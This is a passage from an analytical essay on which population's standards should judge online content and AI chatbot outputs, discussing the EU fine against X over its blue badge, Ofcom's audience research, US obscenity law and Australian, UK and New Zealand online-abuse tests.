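The date of the survey is a bigger problem. In January 2023, Twitter still displayed badges from the old system alongside the paid ones, and users could tell them apart only by opening a profile and clicking. In the researchers' sample of Twitter accounts, about 45% of those with a blue badge had it solely under the old rules, so anyone who took a badge as proof of identity would have been right almost half the time. X began withdrawing the old badges in April, and the Act's duties started to apply to it in August. By then the same belief would have been wrong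 far more often, but nobody had measured how many people still held it.

Of the survey's 299 respondents, 263 also failed its attention check. Xiao and colleagues blamed a confusing instruction and kept these people in the sample because their written answers showed that they were paying attention. That seems reasonable. Those who passed and those who failed gave similar ratings of Twitter's new policy, but this is weak reassurance because only 36 people passed.

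The Commission also repeated the study's suggestion that older people and those with lower digital literacy might be "modestly more likely" to misunderstand the badge. Neither relationship was statistically significant, and the one with age disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors, so the survey is poor evidence that the badge misled vulnerable users more than others.

### X's objections and the Commission's reply

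X attacked the survey on several grounds. Three students and their supervisor had written it, and no journal had reviewed or published it. The sample was small and American. The fieldwork took place soon after the change and before the Act applied. X also argued that many respondents had known about the new rules. Finally, it said the Commission had ignored an earlier study of whether badges make accounts more credible, which was listed in the survey's bibliography.

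The Commission answered that sound methods matter more than seniority, and that a peer-reviewed security conference had since accepted the paper. It considered the earlier study irrelevant because that study was about whether people believe a verified account's posts, not whether they believe the account is genuine, which was the issue in this case. About the sample, it said only that every sample has limits and that the survey was one of many pieces of evidence.

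That deals with the complaint about students, but doesn't explain why Americans' answers should stand in for those of X's users in the EU, who were the reference population. Some respondents may not have used Twitter at all, because the researchers recruited a cross-section of American adults, who could answer "never" when asked how often they used it. The Commission nevertheless called the respondents "users surveyed" when it cited the results as evidence that X's help page didn't work, although the survey hadn't tested the page.

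### An average user that only X wanted

X's more basic objection was that the Commission had to show a real risk of deceiving the "average EU X user", and that this user should be considered as circumspect as the average consumer in consumer law. X said media coverage had made the average user aware of the change.

The Commission did not accept this benchmark or describe an average recipient of its own. It found that X deceived "recipients of its service", and noted that Article 25 protects all of them, whether or not they are consumers. It said that requiring statistical tests in every case would be disproportionate when an infringement is straightforward. It cited recital 18 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which the average consumer test is not a statistical one.

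Consumer law lets judges decide without a poll because it gives them a description of a consumer to reason about. The Commission also dispensed with polling but did not adopt that description, which is slightly awkward. This probably made no difference for the blue badge, since it is hard to imagine a reader who would not be misled by the word "verified" on an account that nobody had properly checked. In a closer case, someone would have to decide how attentive the recipients of the service are, or how many of them must be misled.

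Officials can also guess differently about the same users. Early in the investigation, Germany's Federal Network Agency gave the Commission a cursory assessment that called X's help pages transparent and supposed that press coverage had created "a certain awareness". The Commission disagreed, noting that the coverage X cited was mostly in English, while X had more than 100 million users in the EU, which has 24 official languages. It added that people who joined X later would have missed the coverage. Both views are plausible, and a survey of a few thousand of those users could have tested them.

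### The court challenge

Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, reported that the EU's General Court registered three actions against the decision on 16 February 2026. Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and two X companies the third. The United States applied on 24 September to intervene on X's side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the case is the first challenge to enforcement of the Act to reach that court. The American objections concern jurisdiction and whether Musk and his other companies can be liable for what X does. A Commission spokesperson said the next day that the Commission was ready to defend the decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The court had not ruled by then.

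X.AI makes the argument that matters most for auditors in its own case. According to the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company argues that the Commission stretched "free and informed decisions" to cover users' general perception of the service. If the court agrees, a survey showing that people misunderstand a label would no longer be enough, and an auditor would also need evidence that the misunderstanding affected a decision.

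The wording of Article 25(1) gives the company's argument some support. It prohibits deceiving recipients or "otherwise" distorting their decisions, which suggests that deception matters because of its effect on decisions. The Commission answers that choosing which accounts to treat as authentic is itself a decision, and an important one on a service that presents itself as a source of news. The Commission's reading seems better, because Article 25(2) already leaves most buying decisions to consumer law. If judging a source didn't count as a decision, Article 25(1) would cover little more than settings menus and cancellation screens.

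### Why ask the users

The best reason to use a service's own users as the reference population is that they are the people exposed to it. They see a badge in a fast-moving feed, at the size and in the language the company shows them, while a panel studying a screenshot would examine it more carefully. Users also know the service's conventions, so they can tell whether a chatbot's insult is part of a role-play game they started.

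The other advantage is that a company can measure its users' reactions. Large services already have to count their average monthly active recipients in the EU, because that number determines whether the strictest rules apply. They can also run experiments. X could have shown half of a random sample of users the blue badge and the other half a label reading "paying subscriber", then asked both groups whether X had checked the account holder's identity. The difference between their answers would have shown how much of the confusion came from the badge, without requiring anyone to decide how circumspect a hypothetical person is.

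However, the company controls access to these users, and X had never asked them. An auditor who relies on the company to provide a panel needs the power to choose the sample, because otherwise the company could pick its most satisfied users.

### People who never signed up

A service can also harm people who don't use it. Soon after Twitter began selling badges, someone bought one for a fake account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and posted that insulin was now free. Xiao and colleagues describe hope and confusion among patients and healthcare providers. Eli Lilly's market value fell by billions of dollars before Twitter removed the account about eight hours later, though the researchers caution that it is hard to establish whether the post caused the fall. A shareholder could have lost money that day without having a Twitter account, and a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic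 image may never have used the image generator that made it.

This objection is decisive for systemic risks, and the Act's drafters evidently saw it, since Article 34 isn't limited to harm to users. The objection is weaker against Article 25. The fake account worked because people on Twitter trusted the badge, so a survey of users could have revealed the weakness in advance, though not how far the damage would spread.

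### People who have left, and people who have got used to it

Users also select themselves. Suppose a companion chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 200 find its jokes degrading. Over a month, half of those 200 leave, along with 5% of the other 800. An auditor who surveys the remaining 860 finds 100 who object. The share has fallen from 20% to about 12%, although the jokes are the same. The more objectors a chatbot drives away, the better it does in a survey of its users. Including people who recently left would correct for much of this, but the survey would still miss those who heard about the jokes and never joined.

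The people who remain can also grow used to a design. Experience may make them harder to fool, so a panel of regular users would understate the risk that a label deceives a newcomer. When asked whether something is acceptable, regular users may also overlook things that would shock a new user, because they have stopped noticing them.

The survey shows little sign of the first effect. More frequent Twitter users understood the badge very slightly better, but the difference was far from statistically significant. But the change was only weeks old, so they had had little time to learn. X's claim that publicity had educated its users was in effect an argument that they had grown used to the change, and the Commission's reply about people who joined later is a good one. An auditor can check for this problem by comparing new users with long-standing ones. If new users are deceived much more often,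 the average for all users will look better as the service ages, even if the company changes nothing.

### Which of ChatGPT's users?

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). But the Commission designated it as a search engine, and Articles 25 and 28 apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and distribute it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description well, so the rule that most clearly makes users the standard probably doesn't cover most of what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI must instead meet the duties on systemic risk and independent audits, under which users are one group among several.

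It is also unclear who counts as a ChatGPT user under the Act. The Act counts someone as an active recipient of a search engine if they have submitted a query and seen results drawn from its index. OpenAI's count of search users therefore leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT only for conversation or for advice on something like a divorce. If the Act's duties extend to the chat function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine think they may, an auditor who recruited only search users would miss some of the people with the most at stake.

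## The case for the national public: broadcasting standards

A survey of a service's users leaves out everyone who never signed up. Such a survey would be hard to defend for television, because anyone who switches on a set may come across a programme they didn't choose. Lawmakers have therefore tended to judge broadcasts by the standards of the public as a whole. UK law applies the test of *generally accepted standards* to television and radio, and the UK's regulator pays for research into what those standards are.

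### What UK law requires

Section 319 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to set standards for programmes. One objective is that broadcasters apply generally accepted standards to give the public "adequate protection" from offensive and harmful material. The section doesn't specify how many people must accept a standard for it to count as generally accepted.

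It does tell Ofcom what to consider when setting standards, including how much harm or offence a kind of material is likely to cause, the likely size and composition of the potential audience, what that audience expects, and how likely people are to come across the material by accident. The audience can therefore influence the verdict, but the public remains the reference population. Fans of a late-night comedy channel may enjoy jokes that most people dislike, but the legal question is whether the public accepts such jokes on a channel like that.

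Ofcom puts this into practice through its Broadcasting Code. Rule 2.1 in Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), which covers harm and offence, repeats the test in the Act. Under rule 2.3, broadcasters must ensure that the context justifies any material that may cause offence, such as swearing, humiliation or discriminatory language. Context includes the channel, the time of broadcast, the programmes before and after, the likely audience and its expectations, and the effect on people who come across the material unexpectedly. A programme can therefore offend many viewers and still comply, and Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) states that there is no absolute right not to be offended.

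Some rules in the Code don't depend on public opinion. Rule 2.2 bars factual programmes from materially misleading the audience, and it doesn't mention accepted standards. That is sensible, because a false claim about a vaccine would mislead viewers even if most of the country believed it. Parliament also made protecting under-18s a separate objective.

### How Ofcom finds out what people accept

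The table lists five of the studies that Ofcom has commissioned from Ipsos, a market research company. The 2016 figures come from Ofcom's announcement of the 2016 study, and the 2021 figures come from Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*.

| Published | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Offensive language | 127 people in an online survey, 72 in focus groups and interviews, and 53 more from minority groups |
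| 2020 | Expectations across broadcast and online services | Six public workshops, nine small groups and 24 interviews |
| 2021 | Offensive language | 368 people who rated all 186 words in a survey, plus discussion groups |
| 2023 | Expectations of scheduled and on-demand television | 115 adults in workshops and 15 teenagers in group interviews |
| 2026 | Offensive language | 4,289 adults in a survey, 24 focus groups and 10 interviews |

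For Ipsos MORI's *Audience expectations in a digital world* (2020), members of the public spent six hours discussing clips and invented programmes. They considered what the broadcaster had shown, how, and why. They thought harmful content was more serious than offensive content and were more concerned about discrimination than about swearing or nudity. Most began the day thinking that adults should decide for themselves what to watch. As the discussion went on, they increasingly accepted that some programmes could harm vulnerable adults.

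Ipsos' *Exploring Audience Expectations of Linear and On Demand Services* (2023) used two three-hour workshops a week apart. In between, participants watched nine clips on their own, so that the researchers could record their reactions before other people's opinions influenced them. At first, many said that nothing on television offended or harmed them. They said they were not "complainers", but easily listed what might offend other people. One woman called such content offensive but said she didn't feel offended herself, "because I'm in a lucky position that it's not aimed at me".

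She was willing to judge the content as a member of the public, but it had not hurt her personally. An auditor who wants to know the national public's standards should therefore ask people whether an output is acceptable, not whether it offended them.

The workshops can't show what percentage of the country holds a view, because Ipsos chose the members of each small group for variety. Each group included at least two people from an ethnic minority and at least one person who had seen something offensive, a mix that makes for a better discussion.

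The newest study, Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), gives more precise estimates. Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative quota sample in March 2026. At least 1,000 people judged each of 183 words and phrases, so the average respondent must have judged at least 42. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with five for the 368 people surveyed in 2021. Quota samples aren't random, so these figures are only a guide, but the improvement is substantial.

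Respondents said whether each term was acceptable before and after the watershed, the 9pm point before which broadcasters generally shouldn't show material unsuitable for children. Ofcom then published a guide that for the first time rates each term for both periods. Respondents were thinking about the protection of children as well as their own experience, so the pre-watershed ratings would probably be too strict for a chatbot that only adults can use.

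In the full report, Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), participants consistently tolerated swearing more than discriminatory language because swearing didn't target particular groups. Terms about race, nationality and ethnicity were among the least acceptable, and participants considered some of them harmful at any hour. These views were broadly the same as in 2021, although people had become more tolerant of offensive language on streaming services, where viewers have more choice and control.

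Participants also cared about who was speaking. When a comedian uses a slur that once targeted people like her, some of the audience may think she is reclaiming the word. A chatbot doesn't belong to any such group, so an auditor can't assume that a rating for the comedian's line applies to the same line from a chatbot.

A list of rated words also misses offence that comes from tone. One clip in the 2020 study came from a 4am show on the radio station LBC. The presenter spent a minute mocking a blind man who planned to use a guide horse, and called the story "stupid" and "ludicrous". A filter built on a list of slurs would not flag either word, but many participants thought the presenter had set out to offend.

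Ofcom's staff therefore still have to judge each programme, using the research as evidence. The research serves a similar purpose to the opinion poll in *Gut Springenheide*, the egg-labelling case, but a German judge would order a poll after a dispute had begun, whereas Ofcom does its research in advance and publishes it. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, notes that the 2021 findings were meant to help broadcasters plan programmes and Ofcom make decisions.

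### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Ofcom could save money by counting complaints. It assessed about 28,000 of them in 2019. The trade news site informitv reported that between 2015 and 2019, concerns about swearing fell by 45%, while complaints about gender discrimination rose by 148% and complaints about racial discrimination rose by 224%.

The workshops found the same priorities, so the direction of these changes is probably right. Their size is much harder to interpret. The ratio of complaints about racial discrimination to complaints about swearing rose almost sixfold in four years, and attitudes probably did not change that much. The number of complaints depends on how many people saw a programme, what share of them it offended, and what share of those offended wrote to Ofcom. Any of these could have changed, and a single controversial programme can distort a whole year's figures.

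Suppose five million people watch a talent show that offends 1% of them, and one in 100 of those offended complains, so Ofcom receives 500 complaints. Another programme, on a small channel, has 50,000 viewers and offends 40% of them, but only one in 1,000 of those offended complains, so Ofcom receives 20. Counting complaints would rank the talent show as far more offensive, although the other programme was 40 times as likely to offend a viewer.

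Such differences in who complains are quite plausible. Some participants in the 2020 study's Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi groups had never heard of Ofcom, or didn't know that its rules covered channels aimed at their communities. A regulator that looked only at complaints could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

The same is true of the "report" button on a chatbot, with the added problem that only the user sees a private conversation. Reports still help find outputs that a random sample would miss. An auditor could collect outputs from reports and then ask a representative panel to judge them.

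### The average person in American law

American law also relies on community standards, but it rarely measures them. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set the test for obscenity, a category of sexual material that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
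- It depicts sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In *Miller*, the Court allowed a jury to apply the standards of California rather than those of the whole country. That rule is awkward to apply when one website reaches every state. Jurors can draw on their own knowledge of what people in their area think, and prosecutors don't have to produce a survey. *Miller*'s average person is therefore mostly a constructed standard, even though it refers to a real community's views.

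*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) concerned the condition about value. Two attendants at adult bookshops in Rockford, Illinois, had sold magazines to police detectives. At their trials, the judges told the juries to assess the magazines' value by how ordinary adults in Illinois would see it. The Supreme Court held that the juries should instead have been told to ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, because a work's value doesn't depend on how much local approval it has won. A work can pass this test even if only a minority of people see its value.

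The obscenity test therefore combines a community standard with the standard of a hypothetical reasonable person. Suppose 80% of adults in a state would find a novel both patently offensive and worthless. Their view that it is offensive counts heavily against the book, but it isn't obscene if a reasonable person would find serious literary value in it, even though most adults in the state would not.

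Justice Stevens objected in dissent that reasonable people disagree about value, and that jurors might assume the reasonable person sides with the majority. That risk is real, and it also applies to raters whom an auditor asks to imagine a reasonable person. Still, it makes sense to judge offensiveness and value separately. A national panel could say how offensive an explicit passage is, while people who know the subject decide whether it has value as medical advice or fiction. If the auditor asked the panel only for an overall verdict, members who disliked the passage might never consider its value.

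The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, applies a different test to indecency, which covers sexual or excretory material that falls short of obscenity. Broadcasters may not air indecent material between 6am and 10pm. The FCC asks whether the material is patently offensive by contemporary community standards for broadcasting. In guidance from 2001, it said that this standard is that of the average broadcast viewer or listener, and does not depend on local standards or an individual complainant's sensibilities.

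The FCC's reference population is thus close to Ofcom's, but its evidence is much thinner. It has said that it keeps up with community standards through its dealings with lawmakers, courts, broadcasters, campaign groups and the public. Broadcasters can find its conclusions hard to predict. In 2012, the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against the Fox and ABC networks because the FCC hadn't given them fair notice that brief swearing or nudity could break the rule. A published survey wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, but it would let broadcasters see the evidence before a programme went out.

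### Streaming services and the BBC's online material

The UK is now extending broadcast-style rules to video-on-demand services, where viewers choose what to watch. The UK government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 Video-on-demand (VoD) services* (2026) says that 85% of adults use an on-demand service each month, compared with 67% who watch live television. Until now, on-demand services based in the UK have had looser rules than the Broadcasting Code, and services based abroad have had no UK regulation.

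Services with more than 500,000 average monthly users in the UK will come under a new standards code. The government expects it to cover more than 20 services, including Netflix and Disney+. BBC iPlayer stays under the Broadcasting Code for now. Ofcom's draft of the new code mirrors the Broadcasting Code as far as possible, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Two significant Ofcom consultation documents published*. The draft allows offensive material only where the context justifies it, according to SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services* (2026). The consultation closed on 7 August 2026. The final code is due later in the year and will take effect a year after publication.

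Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a draft published for consultation on 2 July, moves further from broadcasting by applying generally accepted standards to the BBC's websites, apps and social media posts for UK users, including written text. In the list of contextual factors, it replaces the time of broadcast with factors such as how people encounter the material and how long it stays available. The BBC must also take account of the "personalised and interactive nature" of the online experience.

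Neither code covers a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, although the draft for the BBC would probably cover answers from a chatbot that the BBC ran on its news site. Ofcom would then have to decide what the public generally accepts in a text that only one person has read. Under the draft, the BBC should consider personalisation, but that alone doesn't show how personalisation should affect Ofcom's decision.

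### The case for asking the whole country

The most important argument for using the national public is democratic. Somebody has to decide what content a widely used service may provide, and Ofcom's officials have no special authority on what is offensive. Parliament tied them to generally accepted standards, which made it harder for them to enforce their own taste. The argument is stronger for an AI company, because nobody in the UK elected its staff and they may live in another country.

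Survey respondents, though, give their first reaction, usually without hearing any argument, and the 2020 workshops showed that people's views can change within a day. An auditor therefore has to choose between spontaneous and considered opinion. Considered opinion seems the better basis for a rule that will govern millions of conversations, although it costs far more per person. Quick reactions are more useful for judging how people will react to an output when they come across it.

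The public is also easier to define and sample than most other candidates. Statistical agencies publish its breakdown by age, sex, region and ethnicity, so an auditor can recruit a matching panel without help from the company under audit. In September 2025, researchers for New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority surveyed 1,501 adults about broadcast language and weighted the answers to match the census (BSA, 2025). By contrast, the European Commission had no survey of X's European users when it fined X.

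Repeated surveys also show when standards change, and in which direction. British participants in 2026 felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing. In New Zealand, tolerance for strong language fell between 2021 and 2025, partly reversing a long trend towards softer attitudes, according to BSA's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026). A regulator that had projected the old trend forward would have been wrong. But the UK language studies appeared in 2010, 2016, 2021 and 2026, so an annual audit that relied on them could be using opinions five years old.

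### Harms that the majority doesn't feel

A majority may be indifferent to material that hurts only a minority, and Ofcom's own research contains examples. One invented programme in the 2020 study was an Urdu-language make-up contest whose judges preferred the contestant with lighter make-up because "complexion should be fair". Some people in the public workshops were not concerned, and Ipsos MORI noted their limited understanding of the Asian community's culture and experiences. Some participants also thought the humour, the presenter's reputation or the early hour made the guide-horse clip more acceptable, but disabled participants overall found it unacceptable.

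The 2021 study found a similar split over old programmes that show blackface. The Jersey Evening Post reported that some participants, particularly older ones, felt these programmes still had a place on television, while others, particularly young and Black participants, considered blackface highly offensive.

A bigger survey doesn't solve this. Jewish people make up about 0.5% of the population of England and Wales, so 1,000 randomly chosen adults would include about five. If all five found an antisemitic phrase unacceptable, they would add only half a percentage point to the share of respondents who objected. The other 995 would decide the rating, and some of them might not recognise the phrase.

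Defenders of the national standard can point out that the majority does care about discrimination in general. The British public rates racist language as worse than swearing because it targets particular groups. Someone who doesn't feel hurt by a slur can still think it has no place on television. This is a good reply when people recognise the insult, but it doesn't help with the make-up contest, where some participants saw nothing to object to.

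Ofcom has responded by holding separate discussions with minority groups, including Jewish and Chinese focus groups in 2021. These discussions bring in knowledge the survey lacks, but the groups and the survey may disagree. If Ofcom then follows the survey, the discussions have changed nothing, but if it follows the groups, the standard is no longer simply what the public generally accepts. A compromise would be to play the groups' explanations to members of the national panel before they vote, so that the public still decides but better understands what it is deciding about.

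Majorities can also make the opposite mistake and object to something harmless because it is unfamiliar or unpopular. A panel might dislike a chatbot's frank answer to a gay teenager's question about relationships. The danger here is giving public offence too much weight. *Pope* is a useful precedent because it stops a majority from deciding that a work has no value, and Ofcom's Code relies on the right to freedom of expression for similar protection.

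### A broadcast is shared and a chat is private

The other main objection is that the public has a weaker claim over a private conversation than over a broadcast. Millions of people may see the same television programme, including many who didn't want to, whereas a chatbot's reply may have one reader, who asked for it. If a user asks for crude jokes, it is hard to see why the rest of the country should be able to block them. The public seems to accept part of this argument, because participants in the 2020, 2023 and 2026 studies were generally more relaxed about services where viewers choose what to watch.

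However, users don't choose everything a chatbot writes. The person who asked about a disability benefit chose the topic, but not the joke about claimants who fake their symptoms. That user is closer to a viewer who comes across something unexpectedly, and has had less warning than most, because no channel reputation or programme description covers that particular reply. People also post screenshots of chatbot replies, which can then reach an audience the company never asked about.

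Even if each reply is private, the same system produces replies for everyone who uses it. A company's decision to let its chatbot joke about disabled people affects everyone who might receive such a joke, as well as disabled people who have to live with the attitudes it encourages. The public can reasonably claim a say in that decision, much as it can in a television channel's standards.

An auditor could test how far this claim extends by showing the same joke to three groups within a national panel. One group would see it as a reply to someone who had asked for offensive humour, another as an unprompted addition to benefits advice, and the third as a post on a public page. If only the first group mostly accepted the joke, the auditor would have a standard that depended on context, as rule 2.3 does, without asking the public to read anyone's private conversations.

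## The case for the people targeted or most exposed: national online-safety laws

A majority can overlook an insult aimed at a small minority, as some of Ofcom's participants did with the make-up contest. This is a particular problem for laws against online abuse, because abuse usually has a target. Australia, New Zealand and the UK have each tried to give some weight to the target's point of view, but none lets the target alone decide.

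### Two imagined people in one Australian section

Under the Commonwealth of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, can order a service to remove "cyber-abuse material targeted at an Australian adult". Section 7, as Parliament enacted it in 2021, sets three main conditions:

- The material is on a social media, messaging or other internet service that the Act covers.
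- An *ordinary reasonable person* would conclude that someone probably intended the material to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult.
- Such a person, when placed "in the position of the Australian adult", would find the material menacing, harassing or offensive in all the circumstances.

The ordinary reasonable person is a constructed standard, like the average consumer. This person judges intention as an outside observer, but judges offence from the target's position. If a wheelchair user complains about a post, the regulator has to ask how an ordinary reasonable wheelchair user would take it, which may differ from how the complainant took it.

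Serious harm means serious physical harm or serious harm to mental health, including serious distress. It excludes "mere ordinary emotional reactions" such as ordinary distress, grief, fear or anger.

Section 8 lists what to consider when deciding whether material is offensive, including the standards of morality, decency and propriety "generally accepted by reasonable adults", any literary, artistic or educational merit, and the material's general character, such as whether it is medical or scientific. These considerations also appear in Australia's 1995 law on classifying films, under which officials decide what the whole country may watch. The film law also lists the likely audience, which section 8 omits.

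Anyone applying the test therefore has to adopt the target's position and the general public's standards at the same time. Suppose most Australians see nothing wrong with a nickname for people with dwarfism, but most people with dwarfism find it degrading. The two parts of the test then conflict, and the Act doesn't specify which should prevail. The target's position should probably carry more weight, because section 8 only requires the regulator to take general standards into account, and the words "in the position of" would otherwise add very little.

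Section 6 has a different test for children. The ordinary reasonable person must conclude that someone probably intended the material to affect a particular child, and that it would be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child. The test doesn't require an intention to cause serious harm. The reasonable person predicts the effect on the actual child, not on an ordinary child in the same position.

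### A post about a transgender man

In February 2024, Christopher Elston, a Canadian activist known online as Billboard Chris, shared a Daily Mail article on X. The article was mainly about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to a panel on transgender health. Elston called Cook a woman and wrote that people "who belong in psychiatric wards" were writing the guidelines for others who belonged there.

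Cook complained to the regulator. X had found no breach of its own rules, but on 22 March an official acting for the Commissioner ordered it to remove the post, which X then blocked in Australia. X and Elston challenged the order before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider a government decision from scratch. The Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (1 July 2025) sets out both the official's reasoning and the Tribunal's.

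The official thought that Elston deliberately called Cook a woman, probably to mock his gender identity. Elston had about 395,000 followers, so he was likely to know how far the post could spread and how much it could hurt. The official therefore concluded that an ordinary reasonable person would think Elston probably intended serious harm.

On offence, the official considered that the post used Cook to personify Elston's contempt for transgender identity and treated that identity as a psychiatric condition. The official thought an ordinary reasonable person would find this offensive whether or not Cook was transgender, but that his being a transgender man made it worse. On this reasoning, the target's perspective made the post more offensive, but the post would have been offensive without it.

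### How much the imagined person may know

Much of the case turned on what the ordinary reasonable person may take into account when judging intention.

| Party | What the imagined person may consider |
|---|---|
| eSafety | The post, the linked article, Elston's profile, and general knowledge of X and of public debate |
| X | Also the facts about the two men at the time, but not the later reaction to the post or Elston's claim to bear Cook no ill will |
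| Elston | Any evidence that sheds light on the intention, whenever it emerged |

eSafety drew on defamation law, where the ordinary reasonable person stands for the many people who may read something casually. The Administrative Review Tribunal rejected the comparison. It reasoned that section 7 asks this person to work out what a poster intended, not to react to a post, and that Parliament would hardly have given the regulator powers to investigate if it had to ignore what it found. X offered a good example. The message "I'll see you in Melbourne tonight, darling" looks harmless until one learns that the sender is a domestic abuser and the recipient is hiding in Melbourne.

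The tribunal accepted Elston's position because of the extra information. It thought someone who had seen only the post might have been entitled to conclude that Elston intended serious harm.

An auditor faces the same choice when deciding what to show raters. To judge how a chatbot's reply comes across, raters should see roughly what the user saw. They may need more context to judge whether the reply was dangerous, such as the user's mention of an abusive ex-partner twenty messages earlier. Without enough context, even the right panel can give the wrong answer.

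### Offensive, but not cyber-abuse

The tribunal needed only one paragraph to conclude that an ordinary reasonable person in Cook's position would find it offensive to be called a woman and a suitable case for psychiatric treatment.

The tribunal reached this finding without a survey of transgender people, and its evidence about Cook himself came only from the article and his complaint. Psychiatrists gave evidence about the effects of calling transgender people by the wrong gender, but they disagreed. One thought a single post was unlikely to cause serious distress, while another thought this post was likely to do so if its target was on the WHO panel. The tribunal member therefore imagined the target's position. That was probably good enough for this post, but it would be less reliable for a coded insult the member had never come across.

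Intention was harder to establish. eSafety argued that "likely" meant a real chance, but the tribunal read it as more probable than not. It found, for several reasons, that an ordinary reasonable person would not conclude that Elston probably intended serious harm. He denied it, and the tribunal found the denial credible. He had never heard of Cook before reading the article, and he always described transgender people by their sex at birth. He had tagged the WHO but not Cook, and he had done nothing to start a coordinated attack. The tribunal did not doubt that he was indifferent to whether he hurt Cook, but it set the removal notice aside because indifference did not amount to intention.

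eSafety welcomed the guidance on the test, according to Particle.news' *Tribunal Sets Aside eSafety Commissioner’s Takedown Order Against X*, and there is no sign of an appeal. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), in which eSafety lost an appeal in February 2026, is a different case. It concerned whether the tribunal could review an alert that eSafety had sent to X about another activist's post.

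### The proposal to drop serious harm

The government already had a proposal to change the test. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), published in early 2025, found that most adult complaints failed because the test required intended serious harm. It noted that a related criminal offence, which carries up to five years in prison, has no such requirement. One consultation participant asked why the threshold was so high when the only consequence was that a service took the content down.

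The review recommended asking only whether someone probably intended the material "to have an effect on a particular Australian adult". To compensate, it recommended raising the threshold from "offensive" to "seriously offensive".

This could well have changed the result in Elston's case. The tribunal accepted that he wanted the WHO to reconsider Cook's appointment, which is arguably an intended effect on Cook. The case would then have depended on whether an ordinary reasonable person in Cook's position would find the post seriously offensive, a question the tribunal answered in one paragraph. Answering it without asking any transgender people would have been much harder to justify.

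The review also called for regulators to consider the cumulative harm from online hate and to be able to act against "pile-ons", in which many people attack one target. It considered allowing complaints about hate aimed at a whole group, but rejected this because the number of complaints could overwhelm the regulator.

In March 2026, Senator Fatima Payman introduced a private bill to lower the threshold for adult cyber-abuse (Australian Parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government's much wider bill passed in November. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on that bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists removal notices for adult cyber-abuse among the subjects it covers. Anyone applying section 7 now should therefore start from the amended Act, not the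 2021 text.

### How Britain and New Zealand put the question

The UK government's draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 also used an imagined person. Companies would have had to consider whether legal content carried a material risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". If the content was likely to affect a certain group in particular, the company would have had to assume that this adult belonged to that group, so it would have assessed a post mocking deaf people by its likely impact on a deaf adult of ordinary sensibilities.

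The government replaced this imagined adult in the bill it introduced in 2022. Later that year, it dropped the duties about legal content harmful to adults, which critics had feared would lead companies to remove lawful speech to be safe.

The Online Safety Act 2023 kept duties to protect children. It lists some kinds of harmful content, such as material encouraging suicide or eating disorders. Other content counts if it is of a kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number of children" in the UK. Content can meet this test without harming the average child. If a million children see a video about extreme fasting and it seriously harms one in 500, then 2,000 children are harmed, even though the typical viewer is not. The Act doesn't define "an appreciable number", so someone still has to decide whether 2,000 is enough.

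It is too early to judge the results. At a House of Lords hearing in November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties took effect (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). That may reflect slow compliance more than a bad definition of harm.

New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 considers a post's effect on both a hypothetical reasonable person and the actual victim. It defines harm as serious emotional distress. To convict someone of causing harm by posting a digital communication, a court must find that the defendant intended to harm the victim, that the post would have harmed an ordinary reasonable individual in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim.

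The Act also lets a court in a civil case order someone to take material down. One of the Act's principles is that a communication should not be "grossly offensive to a reasonable person in the position of the affected individual". A court can act on a serious or repeated breach of these principles that has caused harm or is likely to.

| Test | Whose reaction or experience counts | How bad it must be |
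|---|---|---|
| Australia, adults (2021 text) | An ordinary reasonable person in the target's position | Menacing, harassing or offensive, with serious harm probably intended |
| Australia, children (2021 text) | The child, as an ordinary reasonable person predicts | Seriously threatening, intimidating, harassing or humiliating |
| UK draft bill, adults | An adult of ordinary sensibilities, from the affected group where relevant | Significant adverse impact |
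| UK Act, children | An appreciable number of children | Significant harm |
| New Zealand, criminal offence | The victim, and an ordinary reasonable individual in the victim's position | Serious emotional distress, intended and caused |

### When a chatbot writes the insult

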